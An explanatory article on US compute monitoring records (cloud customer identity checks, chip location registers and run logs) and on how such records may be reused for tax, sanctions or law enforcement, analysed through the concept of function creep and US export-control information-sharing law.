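# Reuse of compute monitoring records for tax, sanctions, law enforcement and other purposes

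## What compute monitoring records contain and which rules require them

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, specialised processors that do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once and are installed by the thousand in data centres. Nvidia makes the best-known ones. Many AI developers own few of the chips they use and rent time from compute providers, companies that sell processing power over the internet, usually from their own data centres. Customers can therefore use chips in another country, and officials who track only chip shipments will miss this use.

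Compute monitoring records are records of customers' identities, chip locations and computing jobs that companies keep, or send to an authority, so that somebody can oversee the use of compute. American officials and legislators wrote the duties described here mainly for cybersecurity and export control (the limits a state sets on which goods may go to which countries). AI safety researchers proposed similar records to help governments notice when somebody trains a dangerous model. But a file with a company's owners, payment details and log-in times would also interest tax inspectors, prosecutors and, under a repressive government, officials who track its political opponents.

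A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires a company to establish who a customer is and who owns it. Regulators borrowed this duty from banking. Location verification means any method of confirming that a chip is where its holder declared it to be, such as an inspector's visit, a signed statement from the holder, or the chip's response to a signal from a server at a known place. A run log records when a single computing job ran, how many chips it used, how long it took and which account it ran for.

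US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP). According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), TPP is twice the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second at its peak, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The number of steps is doubled because each one is a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 times 16 is roughly the 15,832 that the article gives as the chip's TPP. "Aggregate TPP" is the sum over all the chips in a group.

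### Who holds the records, and for how long

Three American texts matter most here. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers (the 2024 proposed cloud rule). Since 19 November 2026 an export-control rule has covered data centres abroad that supply compute to Chinese and certain other companies (the remote-access rule). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of each exported AI chip (the chip register).

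| Record | Who holds it | What it contains | How long they keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | The compute provider; under the remote-access rule, the chip seller too | Names, addresses, owners; in the 2024 proposal also payment details and log-in addresses | At least two years after the account closes or last sees use, in the 2024 proposal; five years is the general period for US export records |
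| Where the chips are | Chip sellers and data-centre operators; the Commerce Department, if Congress creates the register | Chip model, quantity, destination, current user | Five years for export records; no limit in the register's June 2026 text |
| What ran on them | The compute provider | Start time, duration, number of chips, account | As long as the provider's own policy or contracts provide |

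The two-year and five-year periods are minimums. They fix when a company may delete a file and leave open when it must.

### The 2024 proposed cloud rule

Of the three texts, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) lists by far the most personal details. Its official title instead refers to a national emergency over "malicious cyber-enabled activities". It targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, and its stated purposes include making it easier for law enforcement to request the records.

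It would have applied to "infrastructure as a service", which means rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. That is nearly all of the cloud business, and it would have included free trials. A foreign student with a small web server would have appeared in the same files as a foreign AI company with ten thousand chips.

Before opening an account, the provider would have to obtain from each foreign customer:

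- a full legal name, or every name under which a business trades;
- a street address or principal place of business, and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- for a company, the jurisdiction of its incorporation and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, down to the card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet address;
- an email address and a telephone number;
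- the IP addresses (the numbers that identify a connection to the internet) that the customer uses to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each occasion.

A beneficial owner is anyone who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer or otherwise exercises substantial control over it. Foreign beneficial owners would have to provide the same details as the customer.

Unlike everything else on the list, IP addresses accumulate for as long as the account is open. While a name and a card number only identify a person, two years of dated connections show roughly when that person was at work and often which city they were in.

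The proposed rule would have exempted accounts whose customer and beneficial owners were all US persons. But a provider can't know who is exempt without checking, so it would have had to specify what identifying information it would obtain from every prospective customer. It would then have had to keep foreign customers' files for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. A ten-year customer's oldest records could therefore have been twelve years old, and a provider could have chosen to keep everything.

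A separate section would have required providers to report the training of large AI models with capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities or choosing victims. The department left the technical threshold to later interpretive rules. This is the only duty in the three American texts to report on what a customer ran.

The proposal was not binding in March 2025, when the AGORA database, a public archive of AI laws, copied the text and marked it as proposed. By then President Trump had revoked one of the proposal's two foundations, Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI. Trump had issued the other, Executive Order 13984 on cybersecurity, in January 2021. The department's current plans are uncertain. The proposal is best read as a template that shows how much information an American agency thought it reasonable to collect under a full KYC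 scheme for the cloud.

### The remote-access rule

The remote-access rule is law. It arose because Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent them. According to the National Law Review article, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed the list of top importers in the early 2020s, as data centres there bought chips and sold the computing power into China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

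The rule requires a chip seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The 22 arms-embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran. According to the National Law Review article, 12 million TPP is equivalent to 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. Five of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each, are enough to cross the threshold. An earlier Biden-era rule, which the government never enforced, would have allowed each customer more than twice as much in a year without a licence. The low threshold matters for record-keeping because smaller customers can exceed it, so data centres have to look into more of them.

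Most of the record-keeping follows from export law's definition of "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the seller to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether persons in Macau or an embargoed country own or control any of its customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The 2024 proposal set the ownership threshold at 25 percent or substantial control, but the rule's summary refers to "any direct or indirect ownership or control". Two companies may therefore hold a customer's ownership details, the one that rents it computing power and the one that sold the chips, and the seller has to be able to give those details to BIS.

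Data centres also have duties after chips are delivered. If an operator starts to supply Chinese companies above the threshold with chips it already has, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to two features of the rule that give operators more to check. The rule counts capacity across "linked" data centres, meaning separate sites that share work as one system. It can also apply where a permissible customer uses the compute to train or provide models for a company in an embargoed country, so the operator has a reason to ask about its customers' customers.

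The rule does not require run logs, but it gives providers a reason to keep similar records. BIS exempts computing power that goes only to commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for users. To use the exemption, the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and would probably need some evidence of what the chips were doing to support that report.

Section 743.10 of the export regulations gives the government regular data on chip exports. The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception. In the five countries, a recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States needs no licence if the supplier files monthly reports. A second article in the National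 Law Review (2026) lists the fields: the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional end users, the export classification, the product name and stock number, the total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month.

The companies in the monthly reports are American ones with data centres abroad. The reports cover companies and hardware. They contain nothing about jobs and name no individuals, except where a company's name includes a person's. They would still be a good start for a tax authority that wanted to know what equipment a multinational had put in Malaysia, and when.

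The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported and the text refers throughout to foreign data centres. The 2024 proposal would have covered American providers at home, but it has not been adopted, so the domestic cloud has no equivalent rule.

In its press release, BIS (2026) described a narrow purpose for the rule, to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting computing capacity. According to the release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule. Treasury also houses the federal tax and sanctions offices, but drafting the rule does not give it a right to the resulting records. The rule's legal basis is less settled than its text suggests. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and WilmerHale notes that a bill to give BIS clearer authority,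 the Remote Access Security Act, has not become law. A court could still narrow the rule's duties and therefore the records they require.

### The chip register

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). In June he offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether somebody has diverted a chip to a forbidden country.

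Non-electronic mechanisms would qualify, such as periodic on-site audits or signed statements from a reliable American company that it still controls all its chips. A third option is a ping, in which a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow the area further, usually enough to rule out a country but not nearly enough to identify a building.

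The register comes in a later clause, among the Secretary's enforcement powers. The clause allows but does not require the Secretary to verify the ownership and location of any exported chip, to keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone involved in its design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. Chips in the United States are again exempt, as are chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The text does not limit how long the Secretary may keep entries.

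What the register contains depends on the meaning of "end-user", which the amendment doesn't define. In export law the term has usually meant the party that receives and uses the goods, which for a rented chip is the data-centre operator. On that reading, the register lists hardware and its owners. If the department instead counted whoever is renting the chip, which would fit the reasoning behind the remote-access rule, the register would list cloud customers, and somebody would have to keep it up to date.

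The wording of the Chip Security Act has changed between versions. The March committee text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), while the June text requires verification consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress. An earlier Senate version included a duty to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the location on its licence, or with a different user. The June text has a milder, optional duty to tell BIS when a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not reached a prohibited recipient.

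By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the act in the defence bill. Maggie Eastland reported in the newspaper Business Standard that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott was the last to approve and that, according to people familiar with the talks, the bills had changed little. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the package. Her summary mentions location tracking or inventory monitoring but not a register, so the June wording is the best guide to the register clause, though the final wording may differ. If the final text keeps the deadline, the first mechanisms would be due around the end of 2027.

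Records of chip locations are likely to exist whatever Congress does. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking duties "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but its member Nvidia seems to have disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, said company representatives had told him they could of course do it. Nvidia did not comment. According to Eastland, Nvidia then announced that it would require "neoclouds" (compute providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. Such records depend on supplier contracts, whose terms a company can change without asking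 Congress.

### Run logs and the safety proposals

Identity checks for cloud customers began as a cybersecurity idea in the executive order of January 2021, and AI safety researchers later took them up. In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, that the US government require providers to check customers who rent enough compute to train the most capable models, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones. The threshold would change with the technology so that ordinary customers stayed out of the scheme. They also argued that the same checks would close loopholes in export controls, so even this early safety proposal included a second use for the records.

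In March 2024, Heim, Egan and other colleagues went further in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which proposed that providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules against them. According to the paper, providers already have most of the information for run logs because they need it to schedule jobs and send bills. That information is enough to estimate what type of job a customer ran and how much compute it used without looking at the customer's data or code.

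Suppose a log records one account using 10,000 H100s for 90 days. At 990 trillion operations a second per chip, the account could have performed at most about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Chips in a real training run operate well below peak speed, and at 40 percent of peak the total would be about 3 × 10²⁵. An outsider could tell from four log fields that this customer had probably trained a very large model, and roughly when it finished, which is information a competitor would pay for.

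Mandatory run logs nonetheless remain mostly a proposal. The 2024 cloud rule would have required reports on some training runs, and the remote-access rule covers capacity and ownership. The closest requirements in force are in the European Union's AI Act, and they apply to model developers rather than the companies that rent out the chips. Developers of general-purpose AI models must document the compute and time that training took, and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the customer in the example would have crossed about a third of the way through training.

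## Function creep and how it differs from planned reuse

When officials put records of cloud customers or chip locations to a new use, critics will probably call it function creep. People apply the term to anything from a quiet database search to an act of parliament, so an argument about compute records can easily become an argument about the word. Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

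### What the definition requires

In compute monitoring, the data-processing system is the register or customer file, together with the people and software that search it. Its proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which is less than what it can do. *Function creep*, an explainer on a Utrecht digital-ethics site, gives the example of a hammer, which can crush a skull but is meant for hitting nails. Similarly, a list of chip locations could show which companies are investing most in AI. That use is possible from the start, but function creep begins only when someone starts to treat it as part of the list's purpose.

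"Imperceptibly transformative" describes a change in kind that looks like more of the same. *Mobility, control and technology in border areas* (Dekkers 2019) documents an example, drawing on interviews with officials and 800 hours of ride-alongs with the Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, the force responsible for Dutch migration control. From August 2012 the force used a smart-camera system called Amigo-boras to pick out vehicles for immigration checks on motorways near the border. The responsible minister told parliament that, except in emergencies, officers would not systematically compare number plates with other databases. In January 2016 the force signed an agreement with the police to look for vehicles linked to drug, weapons and human trafficking, among other crimes. Officers had previously been able to act on such crimes only if they came across them during an immigration check, but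 now the system was searching for the vehicles. One interviewee nevertheless said that nothing had changed, because officers already had the power to act on these crimes.

"Contestable" means that people could reasonably dispute the change, and "therewith" means that it is contestable because the transformation is hidden. If a change looks like a continuation, nobody has had to argue for it, and the people it affects have had no occasion to object. In his summary for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, Koops used this to distinguish creep from innovation, saying that creep causes concern partly because nobody has properly acknowledged that the change needs discussion. Without this element, the definition would cover almost any important upgrade to a database.

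Koops calls the label "function creep" pejorative, with overtones of stealth and uncanniness, but using it correctly shows only that the new use should be debated. The people in charge of the system might be able to justify that use. Arif Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, quotes Koops's remedy that they should assess the system regularly and, where creep has occurred, argue that the new use fits the system's purpose or make it more acceptable.

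### Purpose, user and data

Function creep is easier to distinguish from related practices if we ask what the record is now used for, who uses it and what data it contains.

| | Purpose | User | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned reuse | A further purpose that the founding rule names or plainly allows | Same or new | Same |
| Secondary use | Anything other than the reason for collection | Same or new | Same, or a copy without names |
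| Function creep | New in kind, but passes as a continuation | Same or new | Same, or joined to other files |
| Mission creep | The agency's own task grows | Same agency | May involve no records at all |
| Access under a warrant | One investigation | The investigators | Only what the warrant covers |
| A leak | Whatever the recipient wants | Somebody with no right to it | Whatever got out |

Reuse counts as planned only if the founding rule provides for it, whatever officials privately intended. Two of Dekkers's interviewees said that the idea had always been to use the cameras for more than migration, and that officials had started with a narrow purpose because parliament would approve it more easily. In the year of the launch, the minister also told parliament that the government was looking into using the cameras against crime. But the system's announced purpose was immigration enforcement,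 so the 2016 change wasn't planned reuse.

Secondary use is the broadest of these terms, and most of it is routine. A compute provider that consults its run logs to decide how much electricity to buy is making secondary use of them. Some writers, including Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, reserve the term for purposes that exceed or contradict the original one. In their main example, a hospital trains a model to predict psychiatric illness from patients' voices, and an insurer acquires it to assess applicants. European data-protection law does not prevent the transfer, because the model contains only anonymous data. Similarly, deleting customers' names from run logs might take the logs outside data-protection law but still let a competitor learn a lot about how much training is happening and where.

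Mission creep happens to an organisation. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of research on the COVID-19 pandemic, uses the term for a project that expands beyond its original aim, especially one that outlives the crisis that prompted it. *The ethics and value of contact tracing apps* notes that many people don't distinguish mission creep from function creep. If BIS, the export-control office, began to police competition between cloud companies, that would be mission creep even if it never opened an old file. Function creep can lead to mission creep. Dekkers argues that the new use of the cameras unofficially turned immigration checks into crime checks.

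A warrant normally doesn't change the system's purpose. Investigators take what they need for one case, and the provider continues renting out chips. But if thousands of orders arrived and the provider built a permanent search page for the police, supplying evidence would have become one of the purposes of its customer file.

Rules against leaks are poor protection against function creep, because a leak doesn't change what a system is meant to do. The 2024 proposed cloud rule is an example. According to the Federal Register (2024), Executive Order 13984 called for limits on third-party access to the customer records, except where access was consistent with the order and allowed by law. The Commerce Department's draft clause, reproduced by AGORA, makes an exception for access "otherwise consistent with this subpart or lawful". It also suggests encryption and a need-to-know rule for employees.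 The "or" may be a drafting accident, but it means that the clause would have hindered a thief but not an agency with any lawful route to the records.

### Five cases

Suppose the Chip Security Act passes with its register, and prosecutors convict a smuggler using an entry that helps to show that chips licensed for Malaysia ended up in China. The entry has passed from export officials to a court, but it still serves the register's purpose, so this is neither function creep nor secondary use. That might change if prosecutors used the same entry to prove that the defendant had lied to an insurer.

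Suppose the entry now goes to a tax agency that wants to check whether a data-centre operator has declared all its equipment. Both the purpose and the user have changed. Sharing one entry for one audit resembles access under a warrant, and the register's function stays the same. If the Commerce Department sent the whole register every quarter, the register would also become a tax file, and officials could easily present the transfers as routine cooperation. Of the five cases, these quarterly transfers probably fit Koops's definition most closely.

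The data would also change once the agency joined the entries to its own files on income and ownership. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes this effect in medicine, where fragments combine into a portrait the patient never knew anyone could assemble.

Records that are good enough for one purpose may not be good enough for another. An inspector can still use an out-of-date register entry to find the right building, but it is a bad basis for a tax bill. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, identified loss of data quality as a seldom-discussed risk. *Criminal Data Function Creep* studied 104 New Jersey residents whose court and police records had passed into commercial background checks, and found that some of the data in those checks were wrong and some were misleading.

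The 2024 proposed cloud rule is harder to judge, because the Commerce Department expected the police to use the records. The rule's purpose clause (proposed 15 CFR 7.300) says that providers would keep customer files "to facilitate law enforcement requests for such records". The clause also covers carrying out the two executive orders behind the rule, preventing malicious cyber activity by foreigners and safeguarding national security. MeriTalk quotes the department's complaint that foreign resellers might not track who their customers were, which left investigators with little to obtain by legal process. A detective who requested a ransomware gang's payment details would therefore be using the records for one of the rule's stated purposes.

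But the clause doesn't limit "law enforcement" to computer crime. If the detective were investigating illegal gambling, it would still cover the request, and sharing the records would probably count as planned reuse. A customer could object that the section opens with foreign cyber threats, which have nothing to do with gambling. Such a clause specifies in advance who may ask for the records, but not for what purpose.

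A court order for a company's own billing logs is ordinary compelled disclosure, because the company keeps the logs to send invoices and not for a monitoring scheme. However, if the company would have deleted the logs after one year and a monitoring rule makes it keep them for five, an order in the fourth year reaches data that exist only because of the rule. The order still isn't function creep, but the rule lets litigants obtain more than before, and the people who wrote it may never have considered them.

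The definitions differ on the remaining case, in which a legislature openly adds a new purpose after debate. For example, Congress might hold hearings on whether the chip register should also be used for tax enforcement, and then vote for it.

### Lawful, debated and beneficial changes

On one view, reuse that lawmakers have voted to allow is not function creep, though opponents can still call the statute a bad law. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* defines function creep as reuse without clear legal authority or safeguards, and a careful statute supplies both. Koops's wording suggests the same conclusion, since it describes function creep as imperceptible, and a change is no longer imperceptible once lawmakers have debated it as a change.

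Others readily apply the term "function creep" to legislation. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* applies it to American prescription databases, which began as a tool for prescribers before state laws explicitly opened them to the police. The Swedish legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi, in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), applies it to his country's surveillance laws. In the early 1970s Sweden allowed phone-tapping of suspected foreign terrorists whom it could not deport, usually at most three people a year. Official committees refused in 1988 and 1989 to extend such powers to the wider public. When the government later proposed wider powers, which became law in 2007, it cited the old deportation rules as precedent. A 2012 law went further and gave the police access to past phone records without a court's approval.

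The Swedish history suggests that whether a new use counts as function creep depends on what lawmakers debated. Swedish lawmakers voted in public, but on an account that played down how much was new. If Congress debated whether a smuggling register should become a tax register and approved the change, "function creep" would be the wrong complaint. The complaint would be fair if the same power came from a clause on "interagency coordination" deep inside a defence bill, even though that vote would be equally lawful. Critics of an openly debated change still have one strong argument, that customers whose details were recorded before the vote can't withdraw them afterwards.

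A beneficial new use can still be function creep. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* counts the use of phone records against disease as function creep, though it notes that ethical worries usually concern new uses that are less benign than the old. Its everyday example is the driving licence, which began as a traffic-safety measure and became a general identity card. If an electricity company used chip locations to plan its grid, the effects might be entirely good, but a data-centre operator that keeps its sites secret could still object that it was never asked.

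Kornweitz rejects the assumption that function creep is an exception. He argues that designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and that the term "creep" wrongly implies that someone controls how they are used. In his main example, the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to the intelligence services. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would accuse them of supplying data to the Americans and punish them, although the programme said that Palantir had no access to recipients' personal data. The danger came from a use that had not happened. Koops's definition doesn't cover this case because the system's activity never changed. Stretching the definition to cover it would make the term useless, because every sensitive record would count as function creep from the day it was created.

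### Why "national security" hides the change

Nobody can say that a system's proper activity has changed without knowing what that activity was. A purpose as broad as "national security" barely helps, because an official could use it to cover sanctions evasion, industrial espionage, a foreign company's unpaid taxes or a protest group with foreign donors. Officials could then reuse the records for any of these without putting a new purpose on paper, so nobody would have to announce or defend one.

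Dekkers similarly found that Marechaussee officers described their task as the safety of the state and took that to include nearly any crime. The officials who wrote the 2016 agreement with the police also deliberately left out a list of crimes, so that they could add more crimes without signing a new agreement. According to Kornweitz, broad security mandates also let police and intelligence agencies override existing purpose limits.

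*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) proposes a separate concept, drift, for a system that changes direction while its institutional purpose stays the same. The concept describes the problem well, but someone still has to detect the drift, and who uses the records and which data they use are better evidence of it than the stated purpose. If export investigators made nearly all the searches of a customer file in its first year, and immigration officers made half of them in its third, "national security" could describe both years, but the search records would show that the file was now also used for immigration work. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* offers courts a similar test, in which a judge would look beyond the original legal basis to the nature of the new use, the limits on access and retention, the effect on people's rights, and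 the oversight.

Naarttijärvi describes "safeguard rollbacks", in which the aim of a power stays largely the same but its protections weaken. Sweden's 2007 law required particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit a serious crime. Investigators found this hard to satisfy. Since 2015 a significant risk has been enough, and the threshold is lower still for members of a dangerous organisation. A chip register could change in the same way if each search at first needed a supervisor's approval and later did not. The purpose, users and data would be the same, but far more people would appear in the results.

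## How US law lets export-control records pass between agencies

The Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in August 2018, governs who may read the monthly chip reports that began in November 2026. The remote-access rule cites the Act as its authority, as WilmerHale notes. The Act's confidentiality clause is 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement*. It protects a company's records fairly well from newspapers and competitors, but much less well from the rest of the government.

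### From the exporter to the Commerce Department

Suppose a server maker in Texas ships 2,000 AI chips in December 2026 to a data centre in Malaysia that belongs to an American cloud company. Because the buyer is American, the server maker needs no licence as long as it includes the shipment in its monthly report to BIS, in this case by 4 January 2027. BIS then knows who received the shipment and what was in it. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the present five, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), so the reports may come to cover more places.

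The Bureau of Industry and Security has collected such reports for years. Its *Special Reporting and Notification* gives the reporting rules as of December 2025, before the monthly chip report existed. Under those rules, exporters of high-performance computers to certain countries had to give the end user's name, address and telephone number, a contact person and the machines' serial numbers. Those reports go to Commerce's Office of Enforcement Analysis. Chip factories send quarterly reports that include a know-your-customer form on certain chip designers.

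Some reports concern individuals. Under one general licence, companies and universities may let employees from China, Russia and certain other countries work with controlled quantum technology. When such an employee leaves, the employer has 30 days to tell BIS the person's name and, if known, whether they are taking a job in one of those countries or moving to another American employer. This information would probably be more useful to an immigration officer than anything in a chip report.

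BIS can also demand records it has not already received, because the Act lets Commerce issue subpoenas and inspect and obtain the books and records of anyone subject to export controls. That power covers the files that chip sellers keep on data centres' KYC checks. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the Constitution probably allows compulsory reporting of compute metrics but may not allow forced access to encrypted customer data.

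A person can't refuse a BIS demand by invoking the right against self-incrimination. An individual who claims that right receives immunity, so prosecutors may not use the compelled information, or any evidence they find by using it as a lead, against that person. This is the section's only bar on such derivative use, and companies can't claim the immunity.

### The public and Congress

Section 4820(h) requires Commerce to withhold licence applications, reports, investigation files and most other export-control information from the public. A journalist or competitor who requests the Malaysian report under the Freedom of Information Act will not get it unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The clause does not require the Secretary to warn the company before releasing it.

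Congress has much better access, because Commerce must hand over any export-control information requested by the chairman or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction. Either of these legislators, acting alone, could therefore obtain every chip report about a named company. The committee must keep confidential material secret unless the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest, so a majority could vote to publish it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, can also see the records, but its staff may disclose confidential ones only to Congress.

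### Agencies that enforce export law

Officials who administer export controls must share information relevant to enforcement with every agency that helps enforce the controls. The President must also ensure that these agencies exchange the licensing and enforcement information "necessary to facilitate enforcement efforts under this section". The main exception protects intelligence and police sources and methods.

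The quoted words come close to purpose binding, a legal rule that information collected for one purpose may be used only for that purpose or for listed exceptions. They limit why agencies may exchange records, but the Act has no clause on what happens to the records afterward. For example, the Department of Homeland Security investigates illegal exports and also enforces immigration law. If Commerce sends it a file on a suspected smuggler, nothing in 4820(h) prevents the department's export investigators from showing the file to their immigration colleagues, though other laws may, depending on the file.

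### Sharing "on a case-by-case basis"

One sentence in the Act covers agencies that have no export-control role, including the tax authorities, competition regulators and most intelligence agencies. It lets Commerce share licensing or enforcement information with them "on a case-by-case basis". It does not require a written request or a particular purpose, and it sets no deadline for the receiving agency to delete its copy. Reuse of the chip reports is therefore partly planned. BIS described a narrow aim for the remote-access rule, but the Act behind the rule already let Commerce give export records to agencies that do quite different work.

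The limit depends on what counts as a case. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is auditing the cloud company and asks for records of its Malaysian deliveries, that audit is clearly a case. A standing monthly transfer of every report is harder to defend, because nobody would be making a decision about any particular company. Commerce could argue that it considered the IRS's needs once, when it signed an agreement, and that the agreement is the case, but this reading is weak because the limit would then exclude almost nothing.

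A company would struggle to get a court to decide the point. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company can use the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) to challenge an agency's release of its information, and that the criminal law on trade secrets gives it no separate right to sue. But the next section of the export statute, 4821, exempts Commerce's export-control functions from the APA's judicial review provisions, with narrow exceptions. A constitutional claim might survive, but a complaint that Commerce had misread "case-by-case" probably would not.

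It is also unclear whether the monthly report is "licensing or enforcement information", since the exporter files it to avoid needing a licence. The secrecy clause lists reporting requirements separately from licences and enforcement, so an exporter could argue that the sharing sentence doesn't apply to its reports. Winning that argument might leave the exporter worse off, because a more general law lets agencies share what they collect without a case-by-case limit. The Justice Department relied on that law in 1981.

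### The exemption for census and tax data

The paragraph on sharing does not apply to information covered by census secrecy, and it lets agencies disclose tax-return information only as the tax code allows. Both kinds of data have their own confidentiality rules, although census secrecy failed during the Second World War and tax secrecy has come under strain in the recent immigration dispute. Congress did not restrict the sharing of export records in the same way, even though it included these two exceptions in the same paragraph.

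The exception keeps tax returns from export investigators who lack permission under the tax code, but it doesn't keep chip reports from the IRS. A chip report used in an audit would probably become return information itself, because the tax code's definition includes data that the IRS collects to determine what somebody owes. The IRS's copy would then have stricter protection than the original at Commerce.

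### The Justice Department's 1981 opinion

Section 12(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1979 withheld licensing information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary found that release was in the national interest. Long before the 2018 Act, the Justice Department had to decide whether this clause also kept export records from other agencies. The department's counsel for intelligence policy asked whether the Secretary could make one general finding and then routinely give export information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

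In *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, a Department of Justice opinion dated 24 August 1981, Larry Simms of the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Secretary of Commerce could disclose most of this information without making a finding. Executive agencies normally treat the office's opinions as binding, though courts don't have to.

He started from the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which lets one agency give another the information it has collected if doing so is "not inconsistent with any applicable law". The permission covers answers to identical questions, or records kept under identical requirements, from ten or more people or companies, and export licence forms met that test. A House committee report explained that a law banning only disclosure to the public would not rule out sharing between agencies, unless sharing would inevitably break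 the ban. The remaining question was whether section 12(c) banned only public disclosure.

For licensing information from after June 1980 this was easy, because the clause referred to "public disclosure". For older information it said "published or disclosed", which could be read as forbidding any transfer outside Commerce, so Simms relied on the legislative history. Congress was responding to a 1978 appeals court ruling that export information was not automatically exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. In the debates he quoted, members worried that competitors would learn customers' names and prices, and none mentioned other federal agencies.

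For information outside the Paperwork Reduction Act, such as evidence from a single company, Simms had to consider a criminal law that forbids officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. Read literally, that law might cover transfers between agencies, but he avoided deciding whether it did. He reasoned that if the Secretary could release information publicly in the national interest, the Secretary could also release it to the police, and could do so for a whole class of records at once. The President could order a finding that such a release was in the national interest, as Carter had done.

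Simms also identified two limits. Officials who receive shared information face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as the officials who collected it. This deters leaks but does not limit how the receiving agency uses the information. The Privacy Act may prevent Commerce from sharing records about individuals unless it has published the transfer as a routine use or the head of the law enforcement agency has asked in writing for a particular record. The Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so it does not cover the foreign quantum researchers in BIS's files.

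Much of this reasoning applies to the 2018 Act, because its secrecy clause also refers to "public disclosure" and the Paperwork Reduction Act still permits sharing. The 2018 Act goes further than the opinion by requiring agencies that enforce export controls to exchange records.

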